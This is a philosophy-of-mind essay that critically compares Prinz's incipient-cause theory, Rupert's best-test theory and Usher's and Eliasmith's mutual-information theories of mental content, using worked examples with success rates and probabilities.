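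The stronger reading excludes kinds that are too wide but admits some that are too narrow. If the monarch that first caused John's concept was female, then female monarchs meet both conditions, since females in general trigger the concept. Prinz could add that a concept refers to the *widest* kind that meets both conditions. But the class of monarchs and viceroys (butterflies with very similar wings) is wider than the class of monarchs, and it meets both conditions too, since it includes the first monarch and its members generally trigger the concept. The addition works only if Prinz considers natural kinds alone, and he would need a reason for that restriction.

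Artiga proposes a different repair to Prinz's theory, a more general version of the semantic markers. For any candidates X and Y that meet both conditions, we consider the nearest worlds where Xs are not Ys. C represents X if and only if the Xs in those worlds still cause tokens of C. For example, whether John's concept refers to butterflies depends on whether butterflies would trigger it in a world without monarchs.

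Artiga thinks this repair fails as well. In that world, as in ours, John would sometimes mistake other butterflies for monarchs, and the possibility of such mistakes was the reason for not letting every cause determine a concept's content. Counting only what usually triggers the concept would not help, since viceroys and toys might trigger it very often.

I find this less convincing for butterflies than for look-alikes.

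In a world without monarchs, most butterflies still would not trigger John's concept, so a version of the test that requires reliability gives the right answer. But it gives the wrong answer when the rival candidate is *monarch-looking thing*, because viceroys and toys that look like monarchs would trigger the concept, while monarchs that had turned out plain green would not. The test selects the appearance over the kind, as it did with water.

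Prinz's 2000 paper also required Xs to cause C *in virtue of* being Xs, as Artiga reports in a note. Artiga objects that if Prinz could use this phrase without explaining it, he would not need incipient causes or covariation, and the theory would be uninformative. Prinz does explain it. Roughly, an X causes C in virtue of being an X if it would not have caused C without being an X, or if nothing else about the case was sufficient to cause C. But the counterfactual part seems to favour the wider kind. If the insect in front of John had not been a butterfly, it would probably not have triggered his concept, but if it had not been a monarch, it might have been a viceroy and triggered the concept anyway.

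### One concept for two kinds of tree

Artiga's second objection concerns ambiguous concepts. Suppose John applies a single concept equally to trees of kind A and trees of kind B. He has never heard of either kind, and he does not intend to let experts settle what he is thinking about. On Prinz's theory, his concept refers only to the kind he encountered first. Artiga finds this implausible because John has consistently applied the concept to both kinds and encountered one before the other only by luck.

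The appeal to luck is weak, because Ana also grew up on Earth rather than Twin Earth by luck. The strength of the remaining argument depends on which trees A and B are. If they are two species of oak, Prinz may be able to say that the concept refers to oaks, because the first tree was an oak and oaks in general trigger the concept. An example from Artiga's 2012 version is harder for him. A childhood accident has damaged John's sight, so he cannot tell oranges from tangerines and applies one concept to both. The fruit that first caused the concept happened to be an orange. Citrus fruit is too wide a kind to be what the concept refers to, because John does not apply it to lemons. The theory therefore seems to imply that he is wrong whenever he applies the concept to a tangerine, although he treats the two fruits exactly alike.

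Prinz could reply that the incipient cause was an orange-or-tangerine, since every orange is one. But by the same reasoning, Ana's first glass contained H₂O-or-XYZ, which would also reliably trigger her concept. If Prinz admits disjunctive causes, he loses his solution to the Twin Earth case, which worked only because "H₂O or XYZ" was not a candidate.

Prinz has a better answer for *deferential* concepts, whose users let other people determine what the concept refers to. Someone who knows little about minerals may use "jade" for whatever experts call jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Prinz points out that a deferential concept involves a whole community, so it can have several incipient causes. Some people may have formed the concept because of jadeite and others because of nephrite, and the shared concept can then refer to both.

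As Artiga notes, this does not help with John's trees, because John is not deferring to anybody. It also leaves unclear whose encounters count. If one member of the community formed the concept from a piece of green glass, Prinz will not want "jade" to refer to glass. He might count only the experts' encounters, but he would then have to say what makes someone an expert without mentioning what their concepts refer to. Deference also looks like an intention to use a concept as others do, so the ban on intentions applies to it too.

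### The alligator and the crocodiles

The third objection starts from a case that Prinz himself discusses. An alligator causes John to form a concept, but he never sees another alligator and from then on uses the concept for crocodiles. Artiga adds that John ends his life as an expert on crocodiles. The theory still implies that his concept refers to alligators, so his belief is false when he thinks "These live in the Nile".

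One of Prinz's replies is that at some point John forms a new concept, whose incipient cause is a crocodile. Artiga asks when this happens. If the new concept forms at the 56th crocodile, John was wrong about the 55th and right about the 56th, although nothing important changed between them. The 2012 version turns this into a dilemma. If a new concept forms as soon as a new kind of animal triggers the old one, John can never mistake one kind for another. If it forms later, the switch has to be sudden.

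Prinz could reply that the switch is gradual, with a period in which it is indeterminate whether John has a new concept, much as Dretske could accept a learning period with no sharp end. The more serious question is why a new concept forms at all, since Artiga stipulates that John never decides to form one. If it forms because crocodiles now account for nearly all the tokens, then the correlation over John's life explains the change in what he is thinking about, and the "first" crocodile matters only because so many others followed it.

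Prinz's other reply is to accept that John has been thinking about alligators all along. He compares concepts to tools. A tool made for swatting flies remains a fly swatter even if its owner only uses it as a paperweight. Artiga answers that it is a fly swatter because its maker intended it to be one, which does not help a naturalistic theory. He adds that the tool can also be a paperweight, whereas on Prinz's theory John's concept cannot refer to both alligators and crocodiles.

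A comparison with biological functions would avoid relying on the maker's intentions, but it would not support Prinz's conclusion, because biological functions depend on later history as well as origins. Feathers probably kept animals warm before they helped any of them fly, and flight is now one of their functions.

### Circularity and the identity of concepts

Artiga's fourth objection is that the covariation condition may be circular. Counterfactuals are usually true because of facts about the actual world. For example, facts about Obama, Romney and the American political system make it true that Romney would have become president if Obama had lost in 2012. Artiga asks what makes it true that trees would trigger John's concept TREE in nearby worlds. A plausible answer is that TREE means tree, but then Prinz cannot use the counterfactual to explain what TREE means.

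A better answer is that trees would trigger TREE because of how they reflect light, how John's eyes work and which perceptual memories he has stored. Rice (2013), in *Concept Empiricism, Content, and Compositionality*, describes Prinz's concepts as detectors that respond when a critical threshold of features is present. Prinz can explain why a detector would respond to something without mentioning what the detector means, just as an engineer can explain why smoke would set off an alarm without saying that the alarm means smoke. Artiga's charge of circularity therefore fails if it is directed only at these counterfactuals.

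The objection is harder to dismiss when it concerns the phrase "where the thinker has C". To test for covariation, we have to recognise the same concept in different worlds. In another case from Artiga's 2012 version, John wins the lottery, cancels a trip to Morocco and goes to China, where an unfamiliar fruit causes him to form a concept. In all nearby worlds, he loses the lottery and forms a concept of a different fruit in Morocco. If the concept he forms in Morocco is the same one he forms in China, the Chinese fruit does not covary with it, and John's actual concept does not refer to the fruit that caused it.

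Prinz could reply that these are different concepts. He can't distinguish them by the fruits they refer to, since that would be circular. Artiga argues that he can't rely on their roles in John's thinking either, because we can suppose that John draws the same inferences and acts in the same way with both. Prinz could say that the fruits look different, so the concepts have different perceptual parts. This is a good reply to the lottery case, but it identifies a concept by its perceptual parts, and those parts would respond to another liquid in the world where water has changed its appearance. Prinz needs one way of identifying concepts that handles both cases.

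### Which cause was the first?

Prinz's account is simplest when a concept comes from one encounter with one object, but many concepts probably form more slowly. A child may see several dogs, hear one bark through a fence and pet another before she has a stable way of recognising dogs. Prinz describes incipient causes as the things that actually caused a concept's first *tokenings*, but if the child had no concept until she met the fifth dog, the first four helped to form it without causing a token of it.

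The answer also depends on what we count as the concept. Prinz holds that people store perceptual memories of a category in linked networks in long-term memory, and that a proxytype is a small part of such a network that a person uses in thinking on a particular occasion. Rice imagines Alice, who has met no dogs except Great Danes. Great Danes caused her proxytypes to form, and a Chihuahua would probably not trigger them. Only Great Danes meet both conditions, so Alice has no concept that refers to dogs.

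In a 2005 paper that Rice quotes, Prinz replies that the memories in a person's "dog file" are *collectively* under the control of dogs. A memory of a Pomeranian may not respond to a sheepdog, but it belongs to a file that does, and it refers to whatever the file reliably detects. Rice objects that no single representation occurs whenever a dog is present, and that Prinz does not explain how memories drawn from the file inherit its content. The reply may work for people who have met many breeds, but it works less well for Alice, whose file contains only Great Danes.

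Treating the file as the concept also makes its incipient cause less definite. Cain points out that people add to these networks throughout their lives, and some additions almost certainly come from animals that are not dogs. If a fox seen at dusk contributed a memory to the file, then dogs were not its only cause, and its content may be broader than dog. Prinz could count only the earliest entry, but the fox might have supplied that one. In the 2012 version, Artiga makes the same point about monarchs, since nothing guarantees that the first butterfly to cause the concept was a monarch and not a similar species.

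Pictures and toys make this problem common. Artiga suggests that his own concept BUTTERFLY may have started with a puppet, although he has since applied it to butterflies. Because the puppet was not a butterfly, the incipient-cause condition rules out butterflies but allows things that look like butterflies, which would also reliably trigger the concept. The theory therefore seems to imply that the concept refers to things that look like butterflies, at least until Artiga forms a new concept.

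Prinz might trace the cause back through the puppet to the butterflies its maker had seen. That would give the right answer here, but he would need a rule for how far back to go. When Ana drinks from the tap, Prinz wants to stop at the water in her glass, not the reservoir or the rain. The natural rule is to go back through a puppet or picture to whatever it represents, but a theory of content would then have to explain that representation too. And a child who learns about dragons from a picture book has a concept with no dragon anywhere in its history.

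Prinz could instead say that a concept has many incipient causes and refers to the kind that supplied most of them. A file built from nine dogs and one fox would then refer to dogs even if the fox came first, and a file that began with a puppet would refer to butterflies once enough butterflies had contributed to it. This is a more plausible account of how children acquire concepts. It also makes reference depend on how often each kind of thing has contributed, so the first cause loses its special importance.

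## Rupert: a term refers to the natural kind that triggers it most reliably

If Prinz has to count how often each kind of thing contributed to a concept, he has little reason to keep treating the first cause as special. Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, does not treat it as special. On his theory, foxes can trigger a dog representation hundreds of times without becoming part of what it means, as long as dogs trigger it more reliably.

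Rupert states the theory for terms in a language of thought, a hypothetical system of mental symbols that combine somewhat like words in a sentence. His main principle, BT1, is that a term t in the mind of a subject S has the members of a natural kind K as its extension if and only if members of K are more efficient at causing t in S than members of any other natural kind. BT1 applies only if t is atomic (not a compound of other natural-kind terms) and S has no "extension-fixing intentions" towards it, such as an intention to use it for whatever chemists call gold.

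The second restriction keeps BT1 consistent with the ban on intentions. Rupert accepts that intentions fix the extensions of many terms, perhaps most. He means BT1 to cover the more basic terms that those intentions presuppose, which a child probably acquires in the first two or three years. His most plausible example is the infant's term OBJECT, which guides how the infant recognises and handles solid things. He counts natural properties, such as being an object, as natural kinds. He doubts that BT1 applies to most people's HORSE or TIGER, although he uses both to show how the theory works. The same caution applies to PIG, ROBIN and DOG below.

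### Success rates

Rupert measures efficiency with what he calls a success rate:

success rate of K for t = (times members of K have caused t in S) ÷ (times members of K have caused any term in S)

If horses have affected S's thinking on 100 occasions, and triggered HORSE on 45 of them, the success rate of horses for HORSE is 0.45. This is the forward probability that a horse triggers HORSE, leaving out encounters in which the horse has no effect on S's thinking. A horse that triggers HORSE and BROWN together still counts as one full success for HORSE.

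Rupert supposes that horses might cause only 5% of his HORSE tokens, because most come from trains of thought or from other people mentioning horses. But when a horse makes him think anything at all, he nearly always thinks HORSE, so horses' success rate for HORSE is probably above 99%. A cow on a dark night may also trigger HORSE, but cows usually trigger COW. Their success rate for HORSE is therefore very low, and the thought on the dark night is a mistake.

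The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the calculation with what it calls a spreadsheet biography, a log with a row for each encounter and a column for each term. In its example, a subject meets members of three natural kinds 13 times in all. The counts for one term, X1, are these:

| Kind | Encounters | Times X1 occurs | Success rate | Backward probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 6 | 4 | 4/6 | 4/8 |
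| K2 | 3 | 3 | 3/3 | 3/8 |
| K3 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

K2 has the highest success rate, so X1 means K2, even though K1 has triggered X1 more often. The encyclopedia does not give the backward probabilities, but they can be calculated from the same counts, since X1 occurred eight times. If a term meant the kind with the highest backward probability, X1 would mean K1. As with the dogs and foxes at dusk, that result would depend on how many members of each kind the subject happened to meet.

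Only the ranking of the success rates matters, so the highest rate can still be low. Rupert adapts an example from Godfrey-Smith in which a female animal overlooks or misidentifies nine out of ten of the males she could mate with. Their success rate for her term is about 0.1, but the term still refers to them if no other kind has a higher rate. Rupert then adds males of another species that trigger the term more reliably, and supposes that mating with them puts her at almost no disadvantage. BT1 now implies that her term refers to the other species. He isn't sure that this is the wrong result. Artiga and Sebastián object that it would be hard to explain her behaviour, or why she has such a mechanism, unless the term represented males of her own species. Their similar objection about bees and the droneflies that mimic them also affects Usher's theory.

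Rupert's general answer is that his theory is meant to explain human thought. Human beings deliberate between seeing something and acting on it, so the harms and benefits of one fixed response are weaker evidence of what their terms mean. This answer is less convincing for an infant's first terms, which are the ones BT1 covers. Rupert anticipates this objection and replies that even OBJECT is probably at least one step removed from the immediate output of the senses.

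### The restriction to natural kinds

Rupert defines natural kinds as the kinds that are theoretically useful in the non-intentional sciences, such as physics, chemistry and biology. BT1 compares only natural kinds. Rupert thinks it could not solve the disjunction problem without this restriction, because "horses, or cows in conditions that make them look like horses" would be too strong a rival to horses as the term's referent.

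In its notes, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that the theory needs the restriction to natural kinds to rule out disjunctions. For ordinary disjunctions the doubt seems right, since "horse or cow" cannot have a higher success rate than horses, just as "dog or fox" could not have a higher forward probability than dogs. But the theory does need the restriction to rule out a narrower rival, namely cows on the occasions when they look exactly like horses. Their success rate for HORSE would be close to 1, and it could easily be higher than that of horses, some of which are far away or behind a hedge. BT1 excludes these cows only because no science recognises them as a kind.

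Rupert gives two main reasons for restricting reference to natural kinds. One is that a naturalist is trying to explain reference in the vocabulary of the non-intentional sciences. We can picture the naturalist starting with two lists, one of mental terms, described without mentioning what they mean, and one of the kinds those sciences recognise. The naturalist then has to find a relation between items on the two lists that is enough like reference. Cows on dark nights are not on the second list. We could describe them in purely physical terms, but that doesn't make them a natural kind, since we could do the same for all the solid objects that have ever shattered a windscreen.

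The other reason is that psychologists explain more when they assume that natural-kind terms refer to uniform natural kinds. Rupert considers the objection that, if better psychology is enough to justify a choice of candidates, we could simply declare that HORSE refers to horses and COW to cows. He answers that a list like this would leave out what all the right answers have in common, which his theory is supposed to supply. The restriction to natural kinds is a single choice of framework, so there is no pattern behind it that still needs explaining. This answer seems fair, but it makes the success of BT1 depend on a choice that success rates don't support.

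Because of this restriction, BT1 also doesn't cover terms for chairs or money. But Rupert interprets "natural kind" broadly. If biologists have good reason to use several definitions of a species, he would count the groups picked out by each definition as natural kinds. He even considers counting the overlap of two kinds as a kind, so that a male chimpanzee's term could refer to females with the swelling that signals fertility. He admits he is uncomfortable with this, because overlaps between the right kinds might produce many counterexamples to BT1.

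### Drugs, electrodes and the heart

A well-placed electrode might trigger PIG every time, which is more than pigs can do. But a success rate counts only what has actually happened to the thinker, and most people have never had an electrode in their brain or taken LSD. Rupert stipulates that a kind that has never triggered any term has a success rate of 0. What an electrode *would* do is therefore irrelevant. (In a note, he allows that it may sometimes be better to consider encounters that did not happen, but he does not pursue this.)

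The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests two further defences for people who have had such experiences. First, electrodes are not a natural kind, although LSD probably is and brain tumours may be. Second, LSD acts on the brain diffusely, triggering different terms on different occasions, so its success rate for any single term should stay low. The second defence works only for someone who has taken several doses. If a person takes LSD once and it triggers PIG along with a hundred other terms, the other terms do not lower the rate under Rupert's counting rule. The success rate of LSD for PIG is then 1 out of 1, if we treat the dose as one event.

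The heart is a harder case because it is always present. Rupert counts something as a cause of a token if the token would not have occurred had that thing not affected the thinker. By this test, a person's heart is a cause of every term they token. Rupert points out that this makes its success rate for most terms very low. If OBJECT occurs in one of every thousand events in which the person tokens a term, the heart's success rate for OBJECT is 0.001, and ordinary objects have much higher rates for it.

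But the heart's success rate for HEART is low for the same reason. Rupert replies that a low rate is enough if it is significantly higher than the rate of every other natural kind. The heart can't meet this requirement under his own test of causation, because without blood or oxygen the person would token nothing either. Blood and oxygen therefore contribute to exactly the same tokens as the heart and have the same success rates for HEART. Rupert needs a stricter test that ignores conditions present on every occasion. He offers HEART only to show that BT1 could in principle handle such a term, and most people probably have intentions about hearts that would settle what the term refers to. The example still shows that the results of counting actual causes depend heavily on the test of causation used.

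### "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more serious difficulty. A small child often hears the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?", and it makes her think of pigs nearly every time. Real pigs do so less reliably, because she has seldom seen one and does not always recognise it. Suppose that the question has triggered PIG on 39 of 40 occasions and that pigs have triggered it on 7 of 10. If the question belongs to a natural kind, then on Rupert's theory PIG refers to the question, because its success rate is 0.98 and that of pigs is 0.70. The theory compares only these rates, so it does not matter that she has heard the question more often than she has met pigs.

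Rupert did not discuss this case in 1999. He came closest when he remarked that other people's mentioning horses causes many of his HORSE tokens. He treated this as harmless because it doesn't lower the success rate of horses. But the spoken word "horse" also has a success rate, which among English speakers is probably about as high as that of horses. The difficulty therefore extends beyond the unusual nursery question, since almost any spoken noun a child learns could compete with the thing it names.

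Rupert's best reply is that questions and words are not natural kinds in his sense. The encyclopedia assumes that they are, because linguists study them. But he admits only the kinds of the non-intentional sciences, and classifying a noise as a question about pigs means classifying it by its meaning. Acoustics can describe the noise without mentioning meaning, but that noise is not a kind in acoustics, just as things that shatter windscreens are not a kind in physics. Rupert could add that a child who understands the question has already learned a lot of language, and may have intentions about PIG that take the term outside BT1.

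These replies seem right as far as they go. But on the first, PIG refers to pigs only because the theory excludes their strongest rival as a candidate. Retinal patterns, which trigger PIG at least as reliably as pigs do, raise the same issue. The second reply makes BT1 harder to test, because the more familiar an example is, the less likely the theory is to cover it.

In a later paper, *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases*, Rupert (2008) holds that social interaction helps to bring a mental term into the right causal or informational relation to its object. This describes the question's effect on the child more naturally, since the question may be the reason she connects the animal with PIG when she finally meets a pig. But BT1 has no way to count something as a help. Under BT1, the question competes with pigs if it belongs to a natural kind and is irrelevant otherwise.

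### Kinds the thinker has seldom met

In the spreadsheet biography, X1 means K2 because all three of the subject's encounters with members of K2 triggered X1. If the subject had met two more members of K2 and neither had triggered X1, K2's success rate would have been 3/5, below K1's 4/6, and X1 would have meant K1.

Rupert's only comment on sample size is that standards of statistical significance could settle how far ahead the winning kind must be. Neither he nor the encyclopedia applies such a test to an example, but the table's figures can be tested this way. Suppose K1 and K2 were equally good at triggering X1, and seven of the nine encounters with them triggered it, as in the table. There are 84 ways to choose which three of the nine encounters are with K2, and in 35 of them all three trigger X1. So K2 would have about a 42% chance of a perfect score by luck. Scientists usually call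 a difference significant only if that figure is 5% or lower. Even K2's lead over K3 fails the test, at about 11%, so by Rupert's standard X1 does not yet mean K2.

It is also unclear why statistical significance should matter on this theory. Scientists use it to judge whether a sample reflects an underlying tendency. For Rupert, the encounters are not a sample of anything, because the actual success rates determine the extension. If he says the underlying tendency matters after all, the extension depends on encounters that never took place, and he can no longer dismiss electrodes on the ground that nobody has used one. He could keep significance merely as a rule about how large a lead has to be, but the rule would need some other justification.

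The problem is worst for a kind the thinker has met only once. Suppose that 97 of 100 encounters with robins have triggered ROBIN in the girl who learned the term from her father. Then she sees her first bullfinch, and it triggers ROBIN too. The success rate of bullfinches is now 1 out of 1, which is higher than that of robins. If any lead in success rate is enough to determine reference, ROBIN now refers to bullfinches.

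If the lead must be significant, ROBIN does not refer to bullfinches alone, but bullfinches and robins may tie. Rupert has a rule for ties, which he needs for cases like jade. When two or more kinds have roughly equal success rates and all the others have much lower ones, the term refers to every kind in the top group. If robins and bullfinches tie, ROBIN refers to both, and the girl has made no mistake. Rupert could require a minimum number of encounters before a kind is considered. But a minimum of five would give the fifth bullfinch the same unexplained importance that the 56th crocodile had for Prinz.

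Like Prinz, Rupert has to explain what makes tokens on different occasions tokens of the same term, without appealing to what the term refers to. In 1999 he suggested describing such terms using dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a system's state changes over time. In related work from the same period, he argued that a term described in this way emerges from the thinker's causal interactions with her surroundings, which makes it more plausible that those interactions also fix its reference. In *Coining Terms in the Language of Thought* (2001), he returned to how new terms arise, replying to Cummins's argument that causal theories conflict with the role of background theories in perception.

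If terms do emerge like this, the girl must have encountered a fair number of robins by the time she had the term ROBIN. That would reduce the problem of small samples for the kind that shaped the term, but not for a bullfinch that turned up afterwards.

### Dogs and breeds of dog

Rupert illustrates his neat solution to the *qua* problem by asking why TIGER does not refer to mammals. Mammals in general trigger COW, DOG and many other terms, so their success rate for TIGER is far below that of tigers. Someone who knows that tigers are mammals might think MAMMAL every time a tiger appears, so tigers might tie with mammals for that term. It would then refer to everything in either kind, which is all mammals.

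The same arithmetic causes trouble in the other direction. A kind's success rate is the average of the rates of its subkinds, weighted by how often the thinker has encountered each of them. An average is never higher than the highest figure that goes into it. So some subkind always does at least as well as the whole kind, and does better unless all the subkinds have exactly the same rate. Here are some invented figures for a child's term DOG:

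| Kind | Encounters | Times DOG occurs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labradors | 50 | 49 | 0.98 |
| Terriers | 30 | 27 | 0.90 |
| Pekingese | 20 | 12 | 0.60 |
| All dogs | 100 | 88 | 0.88 |

Taken at face value, BT1 implies that DOG refers only to Labradors. The child is then mistaken whenever she applies it to a terrier.

Rupert discusses a version of this problem that a referee suggested, in which "stereotypical" tigers trigger TIGER more reliably than tigers in general. The first of his three replies is that stereotypical tigers are not a natural kind. That is plausible, but Siberian tigers probably are one by his generous standard, and so are female tigers, since he accepts being female as a biological kind and is willing to let kinds overlap. Dog breeds are less clear, although geneticists do study them.

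Another reply is that perhaps no good psychological explanation requires TIGER to refer to all tigers. This might be right for a child who never recognises a Pekingese as a dog. But the child in the table recognises a Pekingese as a dog 12 times out of 20, and it would be odd to count those 12 as errors.

The remaining reply uses the rule for ties. If Labradors and dogs in general both have high success rates, they can tie for first, and the term then refers to all dogs, including the Pekingese. This works only if 0.98 and 0.88 count as "roughly equal". Suppose the child has also met two foxes, and neither triggered DOG. Canids, the family that includes dogs, foxes and wolves, then have a success rate of 88 out of 102, or 0.86. Any tolerance wide enough to count dogs as tied with Labradors will almost certainly include canids too. DOG would then refer to foxes, although no fox has ever triggered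 it.

Rupert accepts near the end of the paper that BT1 gives the wrong result for someone whose DOG responds well to some sorts of dog and badly to others. He proposes that a further principle could then apply. The thinker intends DOG to refer to a natural kind that includes all her samples, and dogs have the highest success rate of the kinds that include them all. With the figures above, this gives the right answer. Labradors are excluded because the samples include terriers and Pekingese, and canids are excluded because their success rate is 0.86, compared with 0.88 for dogs.

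But this solution requires a thinker who can already think about samples and kinds, so it can't work for the early terms that BT1 is supposed to explain. Rupert might drop the intention and build the rule into the theory, so that a term refers to the most reliable kind that includes everything in the sample. He would then have to say what belongs in the sample. If it includes everything that has ever triggered DOG, a single fox seen at dusk makes canids the narrowest kind that qualifies. To leave the fox out, he needs a reason to treat that token as a mistake, which success rates were supposed to provide.

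## Usher: a concept refers to what it shares the most information with

Rupert determines what a term refers to by comparing the kinds of thing that trigger it. Marius Usher makes much the same comparison, but he also compares the representation with the thinker's other representations. In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, he bases both comparisons on mutual information, a measure from the theory of communication that Dretske also used.

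### Two comparisons from one measure

Usher needs a version of the measure that applies to one representation, R, and one stimulus, S. Its usual name is pointwise mutual information. It compares how often R and S occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

i(R; S) = log [P(R and S) ÷ (P(R) × P(S))]

The probability of R and S together is P(R|S) × P(S), so the expression simplifies to log [P(R|S) ÷ P(R)]. It is also P(S|R) × P(R), so the expression equals log [P(S|R) ÷ P(S)] too. The measure is therefore symmetric. If a dog's presence makes R four times as likely as usual, R's occurrence makes a dog four times as likely as usual, and the value in both cases is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The value is negative when S makes R less likely, but the average over all possible combinations cannot be negative (*Generalised Measures of Multivariate Information Content*, 2019).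 People usually mean this average, rather than the pointwise measure, by "mutual information".

To find out what R represents, we compare two stimuli, S₁ and S₂. R shares more information with S₁ if

log [P(R|S₁) ÷ P(R)] > log [P(R|S₂) ÷ P(R)].

P(R) is the same on both sides, and taking logarithms does not change which of two numbers is larger. The comparison therefore reduces to P(R|S₁) > P(R|S₂). To compare two representations of one stimulus, we use the other form of the measure. P(S) then cancels, which leaves P(S|R₁) > P(S|R₂). Artiga and Sebastián combine the two results into a definition. R represents S if and only if

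1. S gives R a higher forward probability than any other stimulus does; and
2. R gives S a higher backward probability than any other representation does.

Only the order of the probabilities matters, so Usher, unlike Dretske, does not have to defend a threshold. Applying the theory also requires less information, since one needs to know only which of two probabilities is higher.

The first condition is unaffected by how common the stimuli are. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder’s SINBAD Neurosemantics*, mentions a vulnerable animal that gives many false alarms. Suppose it is in danger at 10 of 1,000 moments, and that its danger state occurs at 9 of those 10 and at 99 of the 990 safe ones. About 92% of the state's occurrences are then false alarms, so the state usually accompanies safety. But danger triggers the state 90% of the time and safety only 10%, so on Usher's theory the state represents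 danger. His rule is to condition on the object when comparing objects, and on the mental state when comparing mental states.

Base rates do not drop out of the second condition so completely. We can write the odds that S is present, given R, as

P(S|R) ÷ P(not-S|R) = [P(S) ÷ P(not-S)] × [P(R|S) ÷ P(R|not-S)].

The first factor is the same for every representation, so making S itself rarer does not change which representation ranks highest. But P(R|not-S) is an average over everything else the thinker meets. A representation that responds to both dogs and wolves is a good sign of dogs where wolves are rare but a poor one where wolves are common. The second condition can therefore give different results for two thinkers who respond to each kind of animal in the same way but live in different places.

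### A worked example

Artiga and Sebastián explain the second condition with two representations, DOG and MAMMAL. Here are some invented figures for 300 encounters, in which an animal may trigger both representations, one of them or neither:

| Stimulus | Encounters | DOG occurs | MAMMAL occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Cow | 100 | 8 | 85 |
| Pigeon | 100 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 190 |

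The next table checks both conditions for every pair. (For DOG, the forward and backward figures coincide only because DOG occurs 100 times and there are 100 encounters with each animal.)

| Pair | Forward probability | Condition 1 met? | Backward probability | Condition 2 met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOG, dog | 0.90 | Yes | 0.90 | Yes |
| DOG, cow | 0.08 | No | 0.08 | No |
| DOG, pigeon | 0.02 | No | 0.02 | No |
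| MAMMAL, dog | 0.95 | Yes | 0.50 | No |
| MAMMAL, cow | 0.85 | No | 0.45 | Yes |
| MAMMAL, pigeon | 0.10 | No | 0.05 | Yes |

DOG represents dogs, since that pair meets both conditions. When one of the eight cows triggers DOG, the token is false.

Rupert compares only forward probabilities. In this example, his theory would make MAMMAL refer to dogs, because dogs trigger it more reliably than cows or pigeons do. Usher's second condition prevents this, because DOG is a better sign of dogs than MAMMAL is.

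But in this example MAMMAL does not represent anything else either. If we add mammals in general to the list of stimuli, their forward probability for MAMMAL is 180 out of 200, or 0.90, which is lower than the figure for dogs. This is the problem Rupert had with Labradors. Mammals fail the second condition too. A mammal is present 95% of the time when MAMMAL occurs, but 98% of the time when DOG occurs. A representation of a specific kind is often a better sign of the general kind than the general representation is.

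The second condition can't fix the first, because adding a requirement can only rule out referents. This also applies to the nursery question about what goes "oink, oink". If the child has a separate representation of the question, the second condition may stop PIG from referring to it. But the question still triggers PIG more reliably than pigs do, so under the first condition PIG does not refer to pigs either.

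In his 2004 comment, Usher compares a kind only with others "known by the network". This restriction might exclude Labradors for a child who has no representation of them, if we can explain "known" without mentioning content. It does not help with MAMMAL, because someone who has DOG presumably knows dogs.

It is unclear how far this counts against Usher's own theory. Artiga and Sebastián also use the two conditions in a companion paper. In a published comment on Sebastián and Artiga, in *Information and Metacognition*, the philosopher Rosa Cao objects that the theory with these conditions is not the one Usher proposed, and that it has serious defects his lacked. In his 2004 summary, Usher includes both comparisons but does not state that a representation must win each against every rival.

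### Eliasmith's version

Eliasmith (2005), in *A New Perspective on Representational Problems*, connects the two kinds of probability with two points of view. From what he calls the observer's perspective, a neuroscientist shows a cat bars at various angles, records from a cell in its visual cortex, and estimates forward probabilities. The cat has only the activity of its own cells and has to work back from that to what is in front of it, so the animal's perspective corresponds to backward probabilities. Eliasmith thinks neuroscientists and philosophers have neglected the animal's perspective, and he cites Usher as one source of a theory that takes it into account.

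Eliasmith (2005) states his theory in full in a handbook chapter, *Neurosemantics and Categories*. A neural state refers to the set of causes with which it has the highest statistical dependence under all stimulus conditions. He excludes causes inside the nervous system, for reasons related to the distality problem. He measures dependence by mutual information, which he calculates from the joint probabilities of neural states and their possible referents. This suggests that he uses the averaged measure, which takes into account the occasions when a representation does not occur as well as those when it does.

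The averaged measure gives a better result for MAMMAL. With the figures above, MAMMAL shares about 0.48 bits with the presence or absence of a mammal and only 0.19 bits with the presence or absence of a dog. That is because MAMMAL seldom occurs without a mammal but often occurs without a dog. DOG shares 0.57 bits with dogs and 0.20 with mammals. Both representations therefore get the right referent. (MAMMAL also shares 0.48 bits with pigeons, since every non-mammal in the example is a pigeon. We have to count only stimuli that make a representation *more* likely.)

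The averaged measure also favours disjunctions. In the earlier example, the pattern R fired at 45 of 50 dogs and 90 of 200 foxes. If we add 750 encounters with other things, none of which triggered R, then R shares 0.12 bits with dogs and 0.32 bits with dogs-or-foxes. Usher's first condition excludes the disjunction, because its forward probability is lower than that of dogs.

Suppose a cat in poor light triggers someone's dog representation. Eliasmith denies that the representation refers to the disjunction dogs-or-this-cat, because under all conditions taken together the cat has a higher dependence with the person's *cat* representation. If R's owner has a separate representation of foxes, the same reasoning excludes foxes from what R refers to. But it also excludes dogs from what MAMMAL refers to, since dogs have a higher dependence with DOG. In the example, a mammal is just a dog or a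 cow. Neither version of the measure distinguishes the general kinds we want to keep from the disjunctions we want to reject.

Eliasmith would exclude one other rival, cows that look exactly like horses, without Rupert's restriction to natural kinds. His reason is that their description includes the conditions in which someone sees them. For example, one cannot test how a representation depends on cows-in-the-dark under *all* conditions, because most conditions are not dark. On his account, the person who takes the cat for a dog is wrong because the representation's overall referent (dogs) differs from what it depends on most on that occasion (the cat).

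### Error without malfunction

Usher's 2004 comment also gives his main argument against explaining error by functions. On the view he rejects, a representation means whatever evolution selected it, or the mechanisms that use it, to respond to, and errors occur when the system malfunctions. He argues that errors are instead a normal result of sorting things with a noisy brain. A smoke alarm sensitive enough to detect most fires will sometimes respond to burnt toast even when it works properly.

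The comment concerns SINBAD, Dan Ryder's model of how cells in the cortex learn to respond to the sources of correlated properties. One cell might come to respond to a kind of animal whose shape, sound and movement go together. Ryder holds that evolution gave these cells the function of making predictions, and that a cell represents kind K because it makes reliable predictions by responding to K. Usher replies that if the cell's initial random connections had been different, it could have come to respond to kind L and would have made equally good predictions. The function of predicting is the same in both cases, so it can't explain why the cell represents K and not L, which depends instead on which kind the cell came to respond to.

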